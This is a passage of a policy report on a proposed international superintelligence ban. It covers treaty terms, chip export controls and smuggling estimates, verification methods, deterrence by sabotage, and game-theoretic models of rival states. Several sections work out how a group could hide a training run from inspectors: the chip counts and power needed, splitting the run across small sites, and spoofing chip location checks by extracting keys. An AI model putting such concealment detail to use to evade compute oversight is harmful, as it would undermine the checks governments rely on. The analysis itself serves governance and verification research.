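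War could also break out without such an agreement. The AI Futures Project, a research group that published its own plan in July 2026, warns that a race to superintelligence could drive countries to attack their rivals' data centres before falling too far behind, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Both a ban enforced by force and an uncontrolled race therefore risk war, and the better choice depends on which would lead to more attacks.

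The drafters cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear plants as a precedent, though inspectors lost access to the bombed sites afterwards. Gathering chips in declared sites is partly meant to make them easier to disable, so a country that reported its data centres honestly would also give other members a list of targets.

### Miotti's treaty of 2023

The much shorter *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same compute ceiling, the main idea of the institute's draft, two years earlier.

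| | Miotti's treaty, 2023 | The institute's draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training ceiling | 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations |
| Regulated band below it | From 10^21 | From 10^22 |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Nobody may possess or use them | People may keep using them |
| Better training methods | Members review the ceiling every year | Officials can lower the ceiling and ban research |
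| Enforcement body | To be negotiated later | Included from the start |
| Notice to withdraw | 6 months | 12 months |
| Use of force | No provision | Article XII |

Miotti's treaty would have been stricter about products than the later draft. Read literally, it would have banned the use of GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released. But it would have left scientists free to publish better training methods, so members would have had to keep lowering the cap on training compute. The later draft restricts research to reduce the need for restrictions on everyone with a computer.

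Miotti's treaty would also have banned human-level AI, which he defined as AI that performs as well as people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. That ban would raise the same disputes as the early version of the American bill. The treaty would have taken effect after only two countries ratified it, and members were to settle disputes peacefully and report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council. It was much less likely to start a war, but it offered little protection against a country that refused to stop.

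Miotti has since changed his emphasis. The bill his group drafted for Britain does not limit compute, and he now wants countries to begin with bilateral agreements against superintelligence.

### When the ban would end

The draft sets no conditions for lifting the ban, but Scher and colleagues suggest some possible ones in their commentary. Researchers working on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people want) would need several years of success and an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

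These conditions are more detailed than those in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, but neither set specifies who would declare that a consensus exists. In practice the council would decide, and either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely by refusing to agree. Miotti did name a decision-maker, a future international agency that could lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build such systems safely. The proposal does not define what evidence would be enough.

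The AI Futures Project proposes a timetable instead. According to ITmedia, its plan has the United States and China pause new models in 2029, then hold AI at the level of top human experts during the 2030s. Limits would ease from 2040 if researchers had confirmed that AI was safe. The dates would help governments plan, but easing the limits depends on the same unsettled judgement about safety.

The drafters want an agreement that can last for decades in case the safety problem is hard, though they accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the safety research. The drafters answer that early systems might be unable to solve the problem, and that people could not be sure the systems were loyal while they worked on it. The drafters do not promise that the agreement would last. If leaders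 came to suspect that someone was close to building superintelligence in secret, they might decide it was safer to abandon the ban and build it first.

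## AI chip export controls and the checking of compliance

The draft treaty would work only if governments could find the world's AI chips and learn what people were doing with them. The United States has had a similar problem since October 2022, when it first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its controls are meant to keep China behind in AI, while a ban would restrict everyone, but both require officials to keep chips away from people who badly want them. The controls have had some success, since China still has far less computing power than the United States, but smugglers have probably evaded them with hundreds of thousands of chips.

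### Where governments can control the supply

AI chips are easier to control than most goods because a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 needs three scarce things: a logic die that does the arithmetic, stacks of fast memory that supply it with data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic and essentially controls the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the packaging and memory, by value, in 2025. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

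The United States can regulate chips made in Taiwan because its export rules also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The draft treaty would use the same bottleneck by monitoring chip factories. Chips are harder to control once they pass from the factory to server makers, cloud companies and customers in dozens of countries.

China is also building its own supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own chips and has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The bottleneck in Taiwan will matter less as Huawei improves.

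### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. It has tightened and loosened them several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also cover Chinese companies' purchases abroad |
| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule" on worldwide licensing, with controls on some AI models |
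| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports of the chip |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of the stronger H200 to China case by case |
| November 2026 | New limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, and formal end of the Diffusion Rule |

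The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions of the January 2026 change. A company can ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers. The laboratory can confirm how fast a chip is but not what the buyer will do with it.

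Until late 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The October 2023 rule did not expressly cover renting, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

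The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. It also requires licences for most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

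Companies may challenge the rule in court. BIS had previously advised that a company selling computing power was not exporting, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already made the renting illegal, though some companies thought they were complying.

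The House of Representatives has passed the remote access bill, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Other bills in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, let Congress review licences for sales to China, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chip-making equipment. One of them, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), went to the Senate Banking Committee on 30 April. Like the superintelligence bills, these bills will lapse if they do not pass by 3 January 2027.

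### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. One of Nvidia's newer, faster chips counts as more than one H100.

Epoch's researchers estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, they added up alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, discounted them for errors and exaggeration, and allowed for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each one sold, which gave a median of 700,000.

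The agreement between the methods is encouraging, but both rely on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. In the first, the researchers assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25 per cent of the diverted chips, though the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect.

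Two earlier estimates were lower, one by the Washington national security think tank CNAS (2025) and one by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

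These three estimates are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed the CNAS method for its count of dealers. For comparison, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases of foreign chips at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents. If both central figures are right, China has obtained more foreign computing power illegally than legally.

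Courts have confirmed very little of this. The alleged cases in Epoch's list total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90 per cent of that. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. By contrast, a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global covered 1,776 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the total.

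The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The remaining 50,000 or so are unaccounted for, which does not prove that they went to China. American, Singaporean and Malaysian authorities have opened investigations.

Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being diverted. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, says its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low, partly because it examined only six months of government records.

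### Why the controls are only a partial test

Supporters of a ban can argue that this record makes enforcement look harder than it would be under a treaty. Selling the restricted chips is not a crime in China, so dealers can advertise and reporters can phone them. If China joined a ban, its police would have to shut those dealers down. The controls also seem to have had some effect despite the smuggling. Epoch finds that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, although heavier American investment explains part of that difference.

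Opponents can point to how slowly the United States acted even against a company it suspected. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still complaining that the department had been late to restrict those sales. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Treaty members might delay for the same reason, especially if the suspect were a powerful member.

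A ban on superintelligence also has to meet a much stricter standard than export controls do. Export controls can succeed even if some chips get through, because China is still worse off with a third fewer chips. The ban could fail if one group kept enough chips for one large training run.

### How large a hidden site would have to be

Nvidia's B200, a widely used chip, can perform about 2.25 x 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 9 x 10^14. At this rate, it takes about 129,000 chip-days to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the American bill and the EU's AI Act. The table is based on 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

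| B200 chips | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 years | 0.2 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 4 months | 2 megawatts |
| 1,430 | 90 days | 2.9 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 13 days | 20 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 31 hours | 200 megawatts |

A group that wanted to finish in 90 days would therefore need about 1,430 chips. They would cost roughly $45 million at the prices in the Supermicro case. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, they would fill 45 racks. The racks would fit in a hall the size of a tennis court, with the cooling equipment outside. The site would use about as much electricity as 2,400 American homes.

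Different assumptions change the number of chips needed, but not enough to alter the overall conclusion. At 30 per cent utilisation the group would need 1,900 chips, and at 50 per cent about 1,140. Training at 8-bit precision, as some developers do, could nearly halve the number. On Epoch's central estimate, there are enough smuggled chips for about 200 such sites, and on its lower estimate, enough for about 90.

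The November rule would not cover a site much smaller than this. Its threshold for "significant" computing power works out at about 330 B200s, so a data centre could use slightly fewer than that to serve Chinese customers without a licence. One customer using them all would reach 10^25 operations in about 13 months.

### Looking for the building

Researchers already estimate the size of the largest data centres from satellite images, building permits and the number of cooling units. A site that uses hundreds of megawatts also needs a substation and power lines, which are hard to disguise. These methods would probably reveal anyone who tried to compete openly with the leading companies.

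A hidden site with 1,430 chips would probably go unnoticed, because a building that draws 3 megawatts could also be a factory, a cold store or an ordinary data centre that hosts websites. Electricity companies could give inspectors a list of such customers, but a large country has many of them, and a government that ran the hidden site itself could leave it off the list.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends focusing on chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret buildings. Scher also helped write the draft treaty.

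### Counting the chips

The simplest way to count chips is to send inspectors to declared data centres to record each chip and install cameras that show whether any leave. Governments could start immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. These inspections would not show whether a government had declared every site, a gap that Iraq exploited under the original nuclear safeguards.

Engineers are also working on chips that can prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within five thousandths must be within 500 kilometres of the server. This could show, without an inspector entering the building, that a chip registered in Malaysia was no longer there. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear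 to be somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs better protection against tampering.

Both approaches need a reliable starting inventory of chips. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory, but they would also have to find those already sold, including smuggled chips whose owners have good reason to hide them. If inspectors found 99 per cent of 660,000 H100-equivalents, the remaining 6,600 would be enough for two hidden sites. Chips wear out and become outdated, so the missing chips would matter less after several years if nobody could replace them.

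### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell forbidden training from permitted work. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, which resembles bookkeeping for nuclear material. A data centre records what each chip did and for how long. Inspectors check part of the record, for example by rerunning some jobs and comparing the results. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

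A site with 10,000 B200s has 900,000 chip-days in 90 days. A run of 10^25 operations would use 14 per cent of them, so inspectors would have to account for at least 86 per cent of the chip-days to rule one out. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would use only 1.4 per cent, and inspectors would have to account for nearly 99 per cent. Inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

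Rerunning jobs would also expose valuable code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that all parties trust, but they call this "a tall order", and no such place exists for rival governments. Inspectors could instead try to recognise training from a chip's power use. This would expose less, but it would probably be difficult if a state were trying to fool them.

Limiting the connections between chips looks more practical. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model that answers questions sends out only text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models for customers efficiently but would be poor at training a large model together. Scher and Thiergart believe this would need only minor changes to existing technology.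 Inspectors would need regular access to check that nobody had added a cable, but they would not have to read code.

A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip. The processor could record samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and restrict which other chips the chip communicates with. A sealed case might destroy the chip if somebody opened it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. But a government would want to see the device survive years of attacks by a rival's best engineers before relying on it.

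Inspectors might also want to test a finished model. Nvidia's chips already have a protected mode that can run agreed tests without revealing the model to the tester or the tests to the model's owner. This mode could help prove that the model being tested is the one customers use. But current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state, and researchers still lack reliable tests for many dangerous abilities.

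### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

People may be more likely than instruments to reveal a small hidden site. Such a site needs people to buy and install the chips, pay for electricity and write the code, and any of them could talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research, and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects.

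Many of Scher's proposals have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could copy this and also offer asylum to informants and their families. The draft treaty's auditors and interviews have precedents too. American nuclear power stations have had resident inspectors since 1978, and chemical weapons inspectors may interview plant staff. Scher also suggests having several employees from different departments sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. He includes lie detectors but notes that scientists have not found them reliable for screening.

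Governments could add intelligence from intercepted messages, bank transfers and informants. Arms control treaties have long recognised each side's right to use satellites and other national means of verification. But all these methods can be too slow. By November 2026 investigators had been looking into Megaspeed for about two years, whereas the group with 1,430 chips needs 90 days. Tips would have to arrive while the group was still buying the chips.

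Research is harder to monitor than large training runs. Scher cites a finding that developers had worked out about half of the improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so anyone who wants to advance the frontier will eventually need more chips, which will make them easier to detect.

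Scher also expects a ban to work mainly by discouraging people, because most companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. He estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The drop would matter much less if AI systems did most of the research, because a secret project would then need only a handful of people. However, he notes that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists.

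### Training spread over many sites

Developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres. The group with 1,430 chips could, in principle, spread them over 14 sites with about 100 chips each. Each site would need only about 200 kilowatts, so a search for large buildings would not find them. BIS has begun to respond with its November rule, which adds up the computing power of data centres that operate as a linked whole.

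Spreading out also has drawbacks for the violator. The sites have to exchange data over ordinary networks, which slows training and creates traffic that an intelligence agency might notice. More sites also involve more landlords, technicians and deliveries. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of finding each site independently, they would have a 77 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 14, and could then use its records to find the rest. Inspectors would still need to monitor fairly small groups of chips, at much greater expense.

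Better training methods would weaken the checks even more. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after three years the group could match today's 10^25 model with 53 chips instead of 1,430.

### Gains from running a model

A limit on training also does not cover the gains developers make when a model is in use, for example by having it try many answers and choose the best. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement might eventually have to cover running models as well, which would be harder because inspectors would need to know about every copy.

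The chips suited to running AI models are not always the ones that export rules were designed to stop. Nvidia's H20 had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving answers to users. BIS has since limited memory speed as well as arithmetic speed in its January 2026 rule on sales to China. A treaty that counted only arithmetic operations would repeat the earlier mistake, and the error could grow. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

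### Models that anyone can download

Checks on chips come too late for a model whose weights are already public. Thousands of people may have copies, and they can cheaply retrain the model, for example to remove its safeguards. The draft treaty limits such retraining, but someone with a few dozen undeclared chips could ignore the limit with little risk of being caught.

The United States briefly planned to control the export of model weights. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had made them available to download. BIS never enforced the requirement, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

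A ban could still stop developers from training and publishing stronger models, and checks on large training runs remain useful for that purpose. However, a published model could prove more capable than anyone realised at its release, perhaps because users find better ways to run it. Governments could reduce that danger by requiring tests before publication, while the developer can still withhold the model. Defenders of open models would object that outside scientists find many faults only because they can examine the weights.

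## Why rival states would join a ban or break it

Even perfect inspections could not sustain a ban if governments expected to gain by breaking it. Each government would consider the rewards of building superintelligence first, the harm of coming second, and the chance that somebody loses control of it. A simple model with made-up numbers helps show when two rivals would hold back from building it.

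### A model of two rivals

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build superintelligence without knowing what the other will do. If one state builds alone and keeps control, it scores 10 and the other scores −10. If neither builds, or if both build safely and tie, both score 0. If either state loses control of a system, both score −90. These numbers are illustrative.

Start with a fairly low risk, a 5 per cent chance of losing control if one state builds and 8 per cent if both do:

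- A lone builder can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 points.
- The state left behind can expect 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 90 = −14.
- If both build, each can expect −0.08 × 90 = −7.2.

If the risks are 20 and 25 per cent instead, the sums change:

- A lone builder can expect 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 90 = −10 points.
- The state left behind can expect 0.80 × (−10) − 0.20 × 90 = −26.
- If both build, each can expect −0.25 × 90 = −22.5.

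| Risk (one builder, two builders) | A state's choice | Score if the rival holds back | Score if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 8% | Hold back | 0 | −14 |
| 5%, 8% | Build | 5 | −7.2 |
| 20%, 25% | Hold back | 0 | −26 |
| 20%, 25% | Build | −10 | −22.5 |

At the low risk, each state does better by building, whether its rival holds back (5 rather than 0) or builds (−7.2 rather than −14). Both therefore build and score −7.2, although both would have scored 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mere promise to hold back would fail because each state would gain by breaking it. But both would prefer an enforceable ban to a race, so even a government that considers the risk small has some reason to want a ban that also binds its rival.

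At the high risk, a state does best by holding back if its rival holds back and by building if its rival builds, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than about a 26 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. If the risks were 12 and 15 per cent, it would need to be about 75 per cent sure. Verification therefore matters most when governments think the danger is only just large enough to outweigh the prize.

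A state that builds alone breaks even when the risk of losing control is 10 per cent. That figure depends heavily on how bad a loss of control would be. If each state lost 900 points instead of 90, the break-even risk would be about 1 per cent.

### When governments disagree about the risk

Now suppose one government believes the risks are 5 and 8 per cent, while the other believes they are 20 and 25. The first will build whatever the second does. The second can predict this, so it builds too, even though it fears the technology more, because it prefers −22.5 to −26.

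The same thing can happen if both governments are frightened but one wrongly suspects that the other isn't. A government can't prove what it believes. It might play down its fears to get better terms, and a government that was behind might exaggerate the danger to make the leading country stop. Tests can't settle in advance how great the danger is, and experts disagree enough that officials can find one who supports the policy they prefer.

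The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that it is in nobody's interest to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then cut the score for a mutual race to 1, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely, and the score for racing alone to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone.

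After these changes, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But if its rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a nervous government might race just in case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Their tables also omit the possibility that extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. Including it would strengthen the case for restraint.

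Their doubts about how much the winner would gain may matter as much as their warnings about the risk. They argue that a small lead might not be enough for domination, and that rivals could catch up by stealing a model's weights. An article in Lawfare similarly objects that competition in AI has no finish line. If the gain from winning and the loss from coming second were each 2 points instead of 10, a lone builder could expect −2.6 even at the 5 per cent risk. A state whose rival was building could expect −6.4 by staying out and −7.2 by joining in, so holding back would be the best choice in every case. Advocates of a ban could therefore make progress by persuading governments that coming second is tolerable, without changing how dangerous those governments think AI is.

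### Would a ban only move development abroad?

Opponents of a ban often argue that if responsible countries stop, less responsible ones will carry on. Mindplex writes that "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it", and concludes that the only real protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one. The argument about less responsible countries is a serious objection to a ban by one leading country, because in the model a state does worst when it holds back alone. Mindplex's conclusion assumes that somebody knows how to build a superintelligence that stays good, which supporters of a ban deny.

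Lord Browne replies in his commentary for RUSI that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence first and then build a coalition. Britain would risk less than the United States by going first, because it is less likely to win a race anyway. For the same reason, a British ban would remove less of the danger, and much of its value would come from the example it set.

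Miotti's plan to enforce a ban through Western influence over chip supplies addresses the objection more directly, but it works against China only while China needs foreign chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, Miotti's plan could work for some time.

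Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no government would build superintelligence if it understood the threat. They call the race "a race to suicide", but concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Those odds are close to the low-risk case in the model, so they and their opponents disagree mainly about how likely each outcome is.

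For leaders who remain unconvinced, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a coalition that would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives and would use force if necessary. They suggest that few leaders would defy the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain together. This seems right for the leader of a small country, but the proposal offers little help if the unconvinced leader is the American or Chinese president.

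They also point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders don't want to die. The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because they argue that just building superintelligence would be fatal, and North Korea built the bomb despite a treaty, sanctions and threats.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also hold back because they expect a rival to wreck their project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to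 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Under MAIM, states would spy on each other's AI projects and disrupt any that looked like a bid for dominance. They would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this would have less reason to make such a bid. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a project to take months to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to notice and respond.

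Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work. He and Oscar Delaney doubt, for example, that states could reliably retaliate or identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM depends on neither, because the saboteur acts before the project is finished and the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur. This answers the comparison with nuclear weapons well, but a harder objection remains.

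*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, points out that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A country might therefore keep building and risk sabotage. In the low-risk case, a lone builder expects 5 points. If sabotage returned it to 0, any chance of escaping sabotage would make building worthwhile. If sabotage also wasted 2 points of investment, it would have to succeed more than 71 per cent of the time to deter the builder.

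Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if a rival went ahead. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage can probably only delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two series of war games, players representing the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and development slowed but did not stop. MIRI admits that this is a limited sample.

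MIRI also argues that the red line is too hard to see. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could always claim that its latest step was small, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that even insiders struggle to measure the change. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state might need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer an earlier red line, based on chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with ordinary espionage and that vague threats can still deter. For example, the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

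The greatest danger is escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if AI companies became very good at resisting hackers, deterrence would depend on missiles. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training its best model there, and the rival might have nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. A country that hid its data centres could make the standoff unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to war, but argue that any race to superintelligence would carry this danger and that MAIM would at least provide rules for it.

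Other researchers would rather make states less vulnerable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also favours a more resilient AI sector, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that expected to withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to race or attack. But if resilience includes heavily protected data centres, it conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

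### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

Trade measures can make staying outside a treaty expensive without threatening violence. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scher lists it among the models for an AI treaty. Everyone benefits from the ozone layer, so a country could have stayed out, enjoyed the protection that members paid for, and sold cheap CFCs to the members' former customers.

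Article 4 of the treaty made this much less attractive. Members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. They later stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-members too. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it obeyed the same limits. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy and sell, and so more reason to join.

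The treaty also offered rewards. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for new equipment. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

In the low-risk version of the model, a guaranteed penalty of 7 points for building would be enough to change both states' decisions. A lone builder would expect −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get by not building. If its rival was building, a state would expect −14.2 from building too, slightly worse than the −14 from staying out. If violators had only an even chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be 14 points to have the same effect.

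Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips, chip-making machines, cloud computing or AI services to countries outside it. The draft treaty already includes such restrictions for chips and the machines that make them. These measures could work well on countries that import most of their technology, but they would work badly on the United States or China, which are very large markets and control supplies that other countries need. Trade measures are therefore more likely to bring other countries into an agreement between the United States and China than to get those two to agree.

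The ozone treaty also had two advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Chemical companies soon found substitutes for CFCs, so members could give them up and still have refrigeration. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace that scientists in another country could detect.

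### Where governments stood in late 2026

President Trump has said of the AI race, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," according to NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. His administration has preferred voluntary measures at home, including a White House accord in September 2026. On 19 November he told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management.

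The Trump administration uses "superintelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. This could confuse negotiators, because a ban on superintelligence would then mean a ban on all AI. Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

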